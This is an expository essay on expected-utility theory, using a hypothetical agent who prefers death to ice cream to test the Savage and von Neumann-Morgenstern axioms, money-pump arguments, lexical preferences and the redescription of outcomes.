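# Preferring death to ice cream: what expected-utility theory permits, and whether ordinary events may have probability zero

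## Acts, outcomes and expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices ought to fit her beliefs and desires. Under its orthodox version, expected-utility theory, an agent who is unsure how things will turn out should prefer the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of how much she values each possible result, weighted by how probable she thinks that result is. Philosophers, economists and statisticians use the theory to judge, explain and predict choices.

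Suppose someone sincerely says that she would rather die than have ice cream, and she understands what both involve. Most people would conclude that something has gone badly wrong with her, but a decision theorist may not be able to agree, because the theory starts from whatever the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Thoma's handbook chapter, *Decision Theory*, concludes that the theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but places no limits on the content of anyone's ends, so people who think some ends are irrational in themselves will find it incomplete at best. The short answer in the essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* is that its imaginary agent, Alice, can care about anything she likes,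 but the theory can still guide her on the many things she does not care about.

Belief raises a similar puzzle. Someone might be so sure that tomorrow will be dry that she gives rain a probability of exactly zero, and it is not obvious that she has made a mistake that decision theory can identify. Describing either puzzle requires the same few terms.

### The parts of a decision

The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954), defined the terms that most decision theorists still use. A state is one way the world might be in the respects the agent is uncertain about and does not control. An event is a set of states. If a cook is wondering which of a dozen eggs are rotten, there are 4,096 states, one for each combination of good and rotten eggs, and "exactly one egg is rotten" is an event made up of twelve of them. An outcome is what the agent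 ends up with. Savage let anything count as an outcome, including money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God.

An act is an option, which the theory models as a rule that gives an outcome for every state. For example, Ann is at home when an ice-cream van stops across the road, and she doesn't know whether a car will run the red light.

| Act | No car runs the light | A car runs the light |
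|---|---|---|
| Cross the road | ice cream | death |
| Stay at home | nothing | nothing |
| Ice cream regardless | ice cream | ice cream |
| Death regardless | death | death |

The last three rows are constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Ann may be unable to perform the third of these, but constant acts matter because they extend the ranking of acts to outcomes. In Savage's framework, preferring one outcome to another means preferring the constant act that yields the first to the one that yields the second. So the woman who would rather die than have ice cream ranks the bottom row above the row before it.

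With three outcomes and two states there are nine possible acts, and Savage's theory requires Ann to rank all nine. In a realistic problem, some acts will be very strange. Thoma's example is an act that brings the agent great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

If Ann does not know what an act would lead to, because the van may have sold out, then the list of states was too short. She should split each column in two, according to whether there is any ice cream left, so that every cell of the table again has one definite outcome. Savage used this device for a cook who is unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelet, and thought it worked quite generally.

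For Savage, roughly, a person prefers one act to another if she would choose it when those two were the only acts available. A single choice cannot separate preference from indifference, since an indifferent person also has to choose. He suggested adding a tiny bonus to one act and then to the other. If she chooses the act with the bonus each time, she was indifferent. He conceded that this test is slightly circular, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. He still favoured it over asking her to introspect, because he wanted decisions to determine what someone prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead take preference to be a judgement that explains choice. On either view, an observer of an agent's choices has at most her ranking of acts, called her act preferences, as evidence.

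### Ann's utilities

To find the expected utility of an act, take each state in turn, multiply the utility of the outcome the act yields there by the probability of the state, and add up the results:

EU(act) = P(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + P(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + …

Let Ann's utilities be 1 for ice cream, 0.99999 for nothing and 0 for death, and let p be the probability she gives to a car running the light. Crossing has an expected utility of (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p. Staying at home has an expected utility of 0.99999 whatever p is. Ann therefore prefers to cross exactly when p is below 0.00001, or one in 100,000. She crosses if p is one in a million, since crossing then has an expected utility of 0.999999, but stays at home if p is one in ten thousand, which lowers that figure to 0.9999.

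The gap between Ann's utilities for having ice cream and not having it is only 0.00001 because the same scale also includes death, so the small number does not show that she barely cares about ice cream. Multiplying all three utilities by 100,000 and subtracting 99,999 gives 1 for ice cream, 0 for nothing and −99,999 for death. The new numbers lead to the same choices in every case, because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Rescaling in this way preserves the ratios between gaps. On both scales the drop from nothing to death is 99,999 times the drop from ice cream to nothing, and that ratio determines the risk Ann will run.

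Such numbers come from a representation theorem rather than from inspecting Ann. A representation theorem is a proof that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there are functions whose expected utilities order her options exactly as she does. When these are a probability function and a utility function, the pair is called an expected-utility representation of her preferences. Such a theorem shows that someone could describe Ann's ranking as if she calculated expected utilities, whether or not she does.

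### When the probabilities are given

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about lotteries, which are options with a stated probability for each prize. They asked when a utility function could represent an agent's ranking of lotteries.

To measure Ann's utility for getting nothing, we set the utility of ice cream at 1 and of death at 0. We then offer her a choice between getting nothing for certain and a lottery that gives ice cream with a high probability and death otherwise, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of death is one in 100,000, her utility for getting nothing is 0.99999, the expected utility of the lottery.

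The theorem rests on four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Together these two axioms make her preferences an ordering. Independence requires that mixing the same thing into two options not change their order. If Ann prefers ice cream to nothing, she should not prefer an even chance of nothing or death to an even chance of ice cream or death, because the two gambles differ only in that one offers ice cream where the other offers nothing.

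Continuity is the axiom that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, matters less than a sure gain or loss. Many people reject this when the outcome is death, saying that they would not accept any probability of dying, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, and so accept just such a gamble. This is a good reply to people who would cross the street, but it does not apply to an agent who really does refuse every such risk.

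Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies these axioms if and only if it matches the ranking by expected utility for some utility function. They also proved that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Independence has met the most persistent objections. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the other 66. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first case and the gamble for $2,500 in the second. Yet the two cases differ only in a prize common to both options, which under independence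 should make no difference. People who choose this way often stand by it after the conflict is explained, and no utility function over sums of money fits both choices.

### When the probabilities come from preferences

Ann has not been told the chance of an accident on her road, so she has only her own opinion of the traffic. According to Joyce's *Savage's Theory* (2009), Savage wanted to justify maximizing expected utility by deriving it from plausible claims about rational preference. His theorem starts from only a ranking of acts and yields both a utility function and a probability function.

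The ordering axiom carries over, with acts in place of lotteries. The counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, which Savage introduced with the example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Formally, if two acts yield the same outcome throughout some event, replacing that outcome with any other in both acts must not change the agent's preference between them. For example, if two of Ann's plans both leave her with nothing when it rains, her choice between them should depend only on what they bring when it is dry.

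Two further axioms, which have no counterpart in the earlier theorem, make it possible to infer an agent's beliefs from her choices. One requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every event that is not null. An event is null if she is indifferent to what any act yields in it. If Ann prefers ice cream to nothing, she must also prefer it given rain and given sunshine.

The other axiom lets us infer from a person's bets which events he thinks more likely. Savage imagined a man holding a brown egg and a white egg. Someone offers him a dollar if the egg he picks is good, and promises to replace both eggs with sound ones regardless, so that he has no other stake in the answer. If he bets on the brown egg, he evidently thinks it more likely to be good. This inference would fail if he switched to the white egg when the prize fell to a penny, so the axiom requires that his preference for betting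 on one event over another not depend on the prize.

The remaining axioms are mostly technical. The agent must not be indifferent between all acts, since we could learn nothing from her choices if she were. A version of continuity also requires that, whenever she prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so improbable that she would keep her preference if either act's outcome on any one of them were changed to any other, even death. Repeated coin tosses would supply such events, but two states are too few, so Ann's table can only be a coarse summary of a much larger one. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) proves the result from two weaker conditions that also admit some finite sets of states. It omits Savage's seventh axiom, which matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

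An agent who meets these requirements has an expected-utility representation. Her utility function is again unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Her probability function is unique provided that each outcome is worth the same to her in every state.

Violating some of the axioms is, on the usual view, a mistake, as when someone's preferences run in a circle. Other axioms, which decision theorists call structural, can fail without any mistake on the person's part. For example, if her world contains too few states to satisfy the continuity condition, the theorem does not apply to her.

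### A standard for the agent and a description for the observer

Savage said his axioms could be read either as an empirical theory that predicts how people or animals will behave, or as a standard of consistency, much as logic is for beliefs. He thought them crude and shallow as an empirical theory, and wanted them chiefly "to police my own decisions for consistency".

He admitted that he did not see how to refute someone who said that the axioms offended her personal taste and that she would rather follow her taste. He could only report his own experience. When he found that he preferred one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt the same discomfort as when he caught himself in a contradiction. On reflection, he concluded that at least one of these apparent preferences was not a preference at all.

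The theory can serve as a standard for judging actions without requiring agents to calculate expected utilities. Thoma points out that it could be a good test of whether an action was rational and still be bad advice, if people calculate poorly and do better with rules of thumb. What the standard requires also depends on what utilities are. Some theorists think utilities are real strengths of desire, in which case an agent could disobey the instruction to "maximize expected utility". Others, including Savage, treat utilities as a convenient summary of preferences. On that view, following the instruction just means having preferences that satisfy the axioms, and an agent whose preferences violate them has no utility function to maximize.

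An observer has the different task of inferring Ann's beliefs and desires from what she does. According to Thoma, this requires that Ann's choices reflect her preferences, that her preferences mostly satisfy the axioms, and that the functions supplied by the theorem match her actual beliefs and desires. The theorem cannot guarantee this match, because a quite different description might fit her choices equally well.

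Findings like Allais's count against expected-utility theory as a description of how people choose, and they may also weaken it as a standard for how people should choose, even though bad reasoning does not refute logic. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, objects that the normative argument itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. His objection has some force, because Savage invited his readers to test each axiom by asking how they would react if they noticed themselves violating it, and how people react is a matter of fact. If many of them see the conflict in the Allais choices and feel no discomfort, the sure-thing principle loses some of the support Savage claimed for it.

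The observer's difficulty already arises in Ann's case. If she stays at home and has the utilities above, she must think the chance of a car running the light is at least one in 100,000. But she might instead think it is one in a million and care less about ice cream, with a utility of 0.9999999 for getting nothing. Her choice fits both accounts, so to tell them apart the observer would have to see her choose again, for instance between bets on the traffic that don't involve ice cream.

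## Checking a preference for death over ice cream against the axioms

### Is the preference ultimate?

A woman who would rather die than have ice cream may have ordinary tastes and an unusual belief. Suppose she is offered a cone and thinks someone has put a slow and painful poison in it. Taking the cone gives her ice cream if it is safe and an agonising death if it is poisoned, so for her it is not a constant act. Let her utilities be 1 for ice cream, 0 for a quick death and −1 for an agonising one, and let q be the probability she gives to the poison. Taking the cone has expected utility (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q, so she prefers a quick death whenever q is above one half. Anyone who wants to criticize her should ask what evidence she has for the poison.

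We can test whether a belief explains her preference by asking her to suppose that the ice cream is certainly harmless. If she then chooses the ice cream, her preference depended on believing that it might be harmful. If she still prefers death, she may hold another belief about ice cream, such as that eating it would damn her, and we can ask her to set that aside too. If she still prefers death after setting aside all such beliefs, her preference is ultimate, meaning that she ranks the two outcomes this way for what they are.

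*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives a similar case, in which Peter prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to a portion of carrots. Under the model of rational choice, this preference is not irrational by itself, but it is if Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. This assumes that Peter knows mouse droppings can make people ill and that his preference for health applies here, so that he ranks carrots with health both above and below droppings with illness. Most people who claimed to prefer death to ice cream would probably be inconsistent in the same way, because they also want to see their friends next week and know that dying would prevent it. But the inconsistency depends on those other wants, and someone might not have them.

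### Testing Bob

Suppose someone's preference for death over ice cream is ultimate. A single preference between two sure outcomes cannot violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. She has compared the two, so she satisfies completeness for that pair, and the other axioms only restrict how this preference combines with others. For example, if she also prefers ice cream to getting nothing, and getting nothing to death, her preferences are circular. We therefore need to know the rest of her ranking to tell whether she violates the axioms.

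Bob is an agent with a full set of preferences. His utilities are the same as Ann's, except that the values for death and ice cream are swapped.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of ice cream | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of nothing | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |
| Utility of death | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility of crossing the road, if the risk of death is p | 1 − p | p |
| Crosses when | p is below 0.00001 | p is above 0.99999 |

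Bob's preferences satisfy completeness and transitivity because he assigns each option a number and prefers whichever option has the higher one. Independence requires that, since he prefers death to ice cream, he also prefer an even chance of death or nothing to an even chance of ice cream or nothing. He does, because the first is worth 0.999995 to him and the second 0.499995. Continuity requires that he accept some small chance of ice cream in order to get death instead of nothing, and he accepts any chance below 1 in 100,000.

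His preference is also consistent with Savage's additional axioms. He prefers death to ice cream whether or not it rains. We could learn his beliefs by offering him bets with death as the prize and ice cream as the penalty. If he would rather bet on rain than on dry weather, he thinks rain is more likely.

An observer could not tell that Bob prefers death to ice cream from whether he crosses the road to get one. If the chance of a car running the light is one in ten thousand, he and Ann both stay at home, Ann because crossing might kill her and Bob because it would almost certainly get him an ice cream. If the chance is one in a million, Ann crosses and Bob still stays at home, as would someone who is very careful or doesn't care for ice cream. An observer would learn more by offering Bob a choice between death and nothing.

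### Why relabelling always works

Bob's success doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Take any ranking of acts that satisfies Savage's axioms and call it Ann's. For each act f, let f* be the act that gives death in every state where f gives ice cream, ice cream in every state where f gives death, and the same outcome as f in every other state. Now define Bob's ranking by a rule:

Bob likes f at least as much as g exactly when Ann likes f* at least as much as g*.

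If Bob violated transitivity, he would like f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, but not f at least as much as h. By the rule, Ann would have the same pattern of preferences among f*, g* and h*, which is impossible because her ranking is transitive.

The same argument shows that Bob's preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle. If f and g yield the same outcome throughout some event, so do f* and g*. Replacing that shared outcome can't change Bob's preference, because the corresponding replacement would then change Ann's, and her preferences satisfy the principle. The same reasoning covers every other axiom, because each is a claim about all acts or all outcomes and none mentions a particular outcome. An axiom that did, such as "nothing is worse than death", would block the proof.

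Bob's preferences therefore have an expected-utility representation. His probabilities are the same as Ann's, and his expected utility for any act f equals Ann's expected utility for f*. The proof requires every swapped act to be in the ranking, which Savage's theory ensures.

The relabelled agent can be even odder than Bob. If the outcomes also include "ice cream and a dollar" and we do not relabel that one, he will dread ice cream but be delighted to have it with a dollar. We could make his preferences more uniform by swapping that outcome with "death and a dollar for his heirs", but the axioms do not require this.

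There are six ways to rank death, ice cream and nothing without ties. The axioms don't depend on which outcome is which, so if they allow one of these rankings, they allow all six. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about three pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay in defence of expected utility. He writes that coherence "says nothing about which things to value more than others". The structure of Bob's preferences is as good as that of Ann's, so anyone who still thinks he is irrational, as some critics of Hume would, has to object to what he wants.

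### Risking death for ice cream

Continuity does forbid anyone who prefers ice cream to nothing and nothing to death from refusing every risk of death for ice cream, though many people find that refusal reasonable. The axiom requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then she prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C, where both gambles give each prize a chance above zero. If A is ice cream, B is nothing and C is death, she must therefore prefer some gamble that risks death for ice cream to getting nothing.

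No utility function can represent someone who prefers ice cream to getting nothing but won't accept any risk of death for it. If ice cream has utility 1 and death has utility 0, she turns down ice cream at a risk p of death only if getting nothing has a utility of at least 1 − p. She turns it down for every p above zero, so getting nothing must have a utility of at least 1, which contradicts her preference for ice cream.

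Continuity does not determine how much risk Ann must accept. Her limit is 1 in 100,000, but someone whose utility for nothing was 0.999999999 would accept a risk of at most 1 in a billion and would also satisfy continuity.

The usual objection is that death is not something one trades, and many people feel the same about putting a price on life. Yudkowsky describes an experiment from 2000 about a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most subjects were angry with the administrator for even considering the choice.

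Yudkowsky replies that the other needs save lives too. In his example, a dialysis machine costing $100,000 saves three people, and $10,000 spent on teaching nurses to insert central lines hygienically saves a hundred. An administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible must act roughly as if each life had the same price, since otherwise he could save more people by moving money between items. This answers the angry subjects well but gives little support to continuity. Yudkowsky stipulates that the administrator cares only about lives, so the administrator never gives up a life for anything less important. Someone who put lives before everything else could run the hospital the same way.

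A better reply appeals to everyday risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's point about crossing a street for a dropped ten-dollar bill also applies to driving to an ice-cream parlour. Suppose the trip adds one chance in ten million of a fatal crash. The ice cream raises Ann's expected utility by 0.00001 and the risk lowers it by 0.0000001, so she would go even if the road were fifty times as dangerous.

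The objector might say that people who make such trips aren't thinking about the risk and would stay at home if they did. But staying at home has its own risks. If she refuses to accept any extra risk of death for ice cream, she must always choose the option with the lower chance of death, even when the difference is one in a trillion.

That policy is extreme but coherent. In 1952 Melvin Hausner, writing for the RAND Corporation, worked out a version of utility theory without the continuity axiom, in which an agent has several utility functions in order of priority. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* illustrates it with one function for large matters, such as immortality and human extinction, and another for small ones, such as socks and ice cream. The agent maximizes expected utility for the large matters and uses the small ones only to break ties. Such preferences are called lexical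 because they work like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

A lexical version of Ann would compare options by her chance of survival and, only if those were equal, by her chance of ice cream. If we count only the risk from the road, staying at home scores (1, 0). Crossing at a risk of one in a billion scores (0.999999999, 0.999999999), so she stays at home. She would cross only if the risk were exactly zero. Her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and violate only continuity.

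In practice her second number would hardly ever matter, because an agent like this who sees no difference in the large matters should usually keep thinking until she finds one, as *VNM expected utility theory* points out. The essay argues for keeping continuity and reinterpreting "preference" as a preference strong enough to take risks for. On this reading, someone who likes green socks better than red ones, but wouldn't give up even a tiny chance of immortality for them, counts as indifferent between the colours whenever immortality is among the outcomes.

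In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all four axioms, Johan Gustafsson tries to show that lexical preferences are irrational, though he admits that his argument is only "almost" an argument from exploitation. Someone who would give up a candy bar to avoid any risk of death will give it up even to remove a risk of one in a million or one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore get a candy bar from her in exchange for almost nothing. But she does get a slightly lower risk of death, which she prefers to the candy bar. The argument will mostly persuade people who already thought the trade absurd, which leaves continuity with weaker support than the other axioms.

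Dropping the continuity axiom would not help anyone who wants to condemn Bob, because a theory with fewer axioms permits more preferences. Swapping death and ice cream in the lexical Ann's preferences gives a lexical Bob, who would never accept any chance of ice cream, however small, in order to die.

### Money pumps

Savage defended his axioms on the grounds that they are appealing on reflection. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide a further reason to obey them, by showing that an agent who violates an axiom will in some situation pay for something she could have kept for free.

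The best-known violation of the axioms is a cycle of preferences, which can arise in ordinary ways. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when she can't taste a difference. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

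Cleo's preferences form a cycle that includes Bob's odd preference. She prefers ice cream to nothing, nothing to death, and death to ice cream, and a few dollars would not change any of these preferences. She holds a voucher for ice cream, redeemable at midnight. Before then, she pays a dealer a dollar to exchange it for a death voucher, a second dollar to give up the death voucher, and a third to get the ice cream voucher back. Each round of trades leaves her with the same voucher and $3 less, so she would lose $300 in a hundred rounds.

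Bob could not lose money this way. If he starts with the ice-cream voucher, he pays a dollar to swap it for the death voucher. When the dealer then offers to exchange death for nothing, he refuses, because he already has what he most wants. Like anyone with a utility function, he only makes swaps that raise his utility, so no series of them can return him to his starting point with less money.

As it stands, the argument against Cleo has a flaw, which Wolfgang Schwarz explains in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can work backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with ice cream and $3 less. She would rather keep the death voucher, so she would refuse the second offer. She therefore pays the dealer only one dollar, and gets something she prefers to what she had.

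Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump gets around this. The dealer announces three offers, and the first one that Cleo accepts will end the deal:

1. Pay a dollar and keep the ice-cream voucher.
2. Exchange the ice-cream voucher for nothing.
3. Exchange the ice-cream voucher for death.

If Cleo refuses all three offers, she keeps the ice-cream voucher and pays nothing. But she knows that she would accept the third offer, because she prefers death to ice cream. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between nothing and death, and would choose nothing. So at the first offer her real choice is between nothing and ice cream at the cost of a dollar, and she pays the dollar, this time because of her foresight. Bob would refuse the first two offers and accept the third, which gives him his favourite outcome for free.

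Gustafsson uses a similar scheme against people who violate independence. Suppose someone prefers ice cream to nothing, but also prefers a coin toss between nothing and death to a coin toss between ice cream and death. She holds a ticket that gives her nothing on heads and death on tails. If the coin lands heads, the dealer will offer her ice cream instead of nothing, unless she pays him a dollar before the toss. She knows she would accept, which would give her the coin toss she likes less, so she pays. She could have kept her original ticket for free by declining the ice cream.

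Cleo might decide to refuse all three offers and stick to her decision, but Gustafsson answers that she would then have to act against her own preference at the third offer, where she prefers death to ice cream and is free to choose death. She might instead say that ice cream she could have kept for free is a different outcome from ice cream she couldn't. But if agents may redescribe outcomes without limit, nobody's preferences ever form a cycle.

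### Does avoiding losses require expected utility?

Some writers draw the much stronger conclusion that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that leaves her worse off by her own standards than another she could have followed. Yudkowsky says a large family of "coherence theorems" supports this conclusion, and people working on AI safety have used it to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

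The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents who fail to maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's concerns dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems show that people whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can face guaranteed losses, but these theorems place no constraints on preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, connects undominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Reaching the conclusion without that assumption requires adding money-pump arguments, which rely on disputable assumptions about how agents choose.

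Thornley mainly argues against completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't change that. By Savage's small-bonus test she isn't indifferent, so her preferences are incomplete. A dealer could let her exchange the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. She would lose a dollar without ever choosing something she liked less than the alternative.

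But her preferences don't force her to make both exchanges. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone. If she knows what offers are coming, the policy protects her from every pump of this kind and never requires her to act against a preference. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a formal rule for choosing over time that is meant to give the same protection to agents with such gaps in their preferences.

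An agent with gaps in her preferences cannot have an expected-utility representation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that Gustafsson argues for completeness first, then relies on it to argue for the other axioms. The argument against Cleo still holds, since the Upfront Money Pump doesn't depend on completeness. Many philosophers already doubted completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent be able to fill those gaps without violating the other requirements.

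Defenders of coherence arguments have several replies. *Why Not Subagents*, for example, argues that an agent who avoids dominated strategies will end up maximizing a utility function. Thornley responds that the paper considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the agent judges each trade separately and never looks ahead.

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a small theorem that involves no dealers or trades. Their agent moves through a series of situations, knowing where each move leads, and cares only about where she ends up. If she could go anywhere at every step but always stays where she is, her behaviour can be optimal only if she values all the final situations equally. This partly answers the complaint, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* repeats, that even an agent who does nothing maximizes some utility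 function. That is trivially true if utility can attach to anything, including doing nothing, but much less so if only final outcomes count. The theorem leaves out uncertainty and assumes that the agent can compare any two final situations. An agent who couldn't compare them might also stay where she was, without passing up anything she preferred.

The strongest reply concerns Thornley's policy itself. When the dealer offers the woman the egg for her album, she can no longer have both the egg and the dollar, and Gustafsson doesn't see why an option she has lost should affect what she does now. If it shouldn't, she may accept the egg and end up without the dollar she could have had with it. Thornley can answer that she doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she gives up nothing she wants by basing this choice on her past ones.

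## Choosing how finely to describe outcomes

### Splitting ice cream in two

Dora's preferences form a cycle that runs the opposite way from Cleo's. She chooses ice cream over death, death over nothing, and nothing over ice cream. As with any cycle, no utility function over the three outcomes fits her choices.

Dora denies contradicting herself. She says ice cream tastes of victory when she has just turned down death, and of greed when she could have gone without. She therefore counts two outcomes where an observer would count one, and ranks four outcomes in all.

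| Outcome | Dora's utility |
|---|---|
| Ice cream, having refused death | 3 |
| Death | 2 |
| Nothing | 1 |
| Ice cream, having refused to go without | 0 |

These utilities predict each of her choices, and the cycle is gone. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) gives the general method. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever A, B and C are, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", then rank the first above B and C and the second below them.

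We could also split all three of Dora's outcomes by the alternative she refused, which gives six outcomes. Each appears in only one of her choices, so we can give a utility of 1 to whatever she takes and 0 to whatever she leaves. Her three choices, each between two options, can go eight ways. With three outcomes, six of the eight patterns match a ranking and two are cycles. With six outcomes, all eight match a ranking, so transitivity rules out none of them.

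### Sensible people who need fine descriptions

If we forbade splitting outcomes like this, we would have to call some people irrational who seem reasonable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. If we describe each outcome only by the fruit the guest gets, these preferences are cyclic. But that description omits the guest's wish not to take the better apple from a friend.

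Alice, the imaginary agent who can care about anything she likes, has a similar problem. She manages a team and has just decided to give Bob the same large bonus as last year. The head of another division then emails to ask whether she can recommend anyone for a new project. Bob would love the project and would be good at it, but Alice can't spare him, so she doesn't recommend him. She feels bad about this and raises his bonus to make up for it. On reflection, she still thinks he should get the larger bonus, simply because she could have recommended him and didn't.

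If the outcomes are just bonuses of different sizes, Alice is inconsistent. She preferred the old bonus to a larger one until the email gave her another option. She rejected that option, but it reversed her preference between the two bonuses. Someone who ranks her options once and always picks the highest cannot do this. The inconsistency disappears if we treat a larger bonus that makes up for a lost opportunity as a different outcome from a larger bonus that comes unprompted.

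The essay about Alice accepts this description only if she can state her wish as a wish about the world, such as that Bob should get more whenever the company could have moved him and decided not to. She would then want him to have the money even if a colleague had made the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows finer descriptions, which can distinguish a lie the agent tells from a lie someone else tells. On that view, Alice could care specifically about making up for her own decisions.

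Redescribing outcomes can also remove apparent violations of independence. In the first Allais choice, someone who gambles and draws the losing ticket has given up a certain $2,400, and may regret it bitterly. In the second choice, she would probably have won nothing anyway. If "nothing, after giving up a sure $2,400" counts as a separate outcome, the two choices no longer differ only in a prize common to both options, and the usual answers are consistent with independence.

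### Comparisons that nobody could offer

Detailed outcomes cause trouble in Savage's theory because it requires the agent to rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. The philosopher John Broome calls this requirement the Rectangular Field Assumption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone is buying drinks for the weekend and enjoys lemonade more when it is hot, so her outcomes must include "lemonade in hot weather". She must then rank an act that gives her lemonade in hot weather on a cold day.

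Dora must likewise rank a constant act that yields "ice cream, having refused death" in every state, including those in which nobody offered her death. She must also compare this act with getting nothing for certain, a choice no one could offer her. If she chose ice cream over nothing, she would not have refused death, so she would get the other ice-cream outcome. Her four outcomes form six pairs, but she could face only three of them as choices. If she split each of the three original outcomes in two, there would be fifteen pairs and still only three possible choices.

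Transitivity does restrict the other comparisons. Dora ranks getting ice cream after refusing death above death, and death above nothing, so she must also rank that ice cream above nothing. The philosopher James Dreier calls such preferences non-practical, and thinks people can discover them by imagination. Dora would have to imagine the ice cream with its taste of victory and ask whether she would want it more than nothing. If she would not, her preferences are inconsistent even under her own description of the outcomes.

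An observer can't watch Dora make this comparison, but he could come close by letting her choose between two counters, one offering ice cream or death and the other offering ice cream or nothing. At the first she would take the ice cream, which is worth 3 to her, and at the second she would take nothing, which is worth 1, so she should go to the first. If she avoids it, we have reason to doubt her story about victory and greed, unless she splits her outcomes again by saying that she also cares which counter she turned down.

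Decision theory can avoid some of these strange acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that Gaifman and Liu obtained essentially Savage's result in 2018 with only two distinct constant acts. Jeffrey's theory does without the Rectangular Field Assumption. The agent ranks only propositions she thinks possible, according to how desirable it would be for them to be true. Dora can compare "I have ice cream and refused death" with "I have nothing" as two pieces of news, even though nobody could make her choose between them.

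In Jeffrey's theory, plain ice cream also has a value, which is the average of the values of its two versions, weighted by how likely each is if Dora has ice cream. If they are equally likely, the average is 1.5, less than the value of death. Dora still chooses ice cream over death, because when those are her options she knows which version she would get. So, as Mamou points out about a similar case, changing to Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether an agent may split her outcomes. She can still say that the plain proposition didn't describe what she was choosing.

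### Broome's argument for required indifference

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, thinks that unlimited redescription defeats moderate Humeanism, a popular view on which no preference is irrational by itself but some combinations are. Extreme Humeans think that rationality places no limits on preferences. A moderate Humean would say that Bob is rational and Cleo is not.

Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks staying home when he could be climbing would be cowardly. Maurice can escape the charge of inconsistency by distinguishing staying home as a coward from staying home without being one.

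If a moderate Humean lets people distinguish outcomes however they like, transitivity permits every pattern of choices, and she has no grounds for criticizing Cleo. To avoid this, she could insist that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Or she could let people distinguish outcomes freely but require indifference between some of those outcomes. Broome regards these as essentially the same condition.

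Suppose rationality requires Dora to be indifferent between her two ice-cream outcomes: having ice cream after refusing death, and having it after refusing to go without. She prefers the first to death, death to nothing, and nothing to the second. Because she must value the two ice-cream outcomes equally, her preferences are cyclic again, so this one requirement is enough to make them violate transitivity.

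The moderate Humean cannot accept such a requirement, because it would make a preference between the two ice-cream outcomes irrational whatever else Dora wanted. In a passage Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

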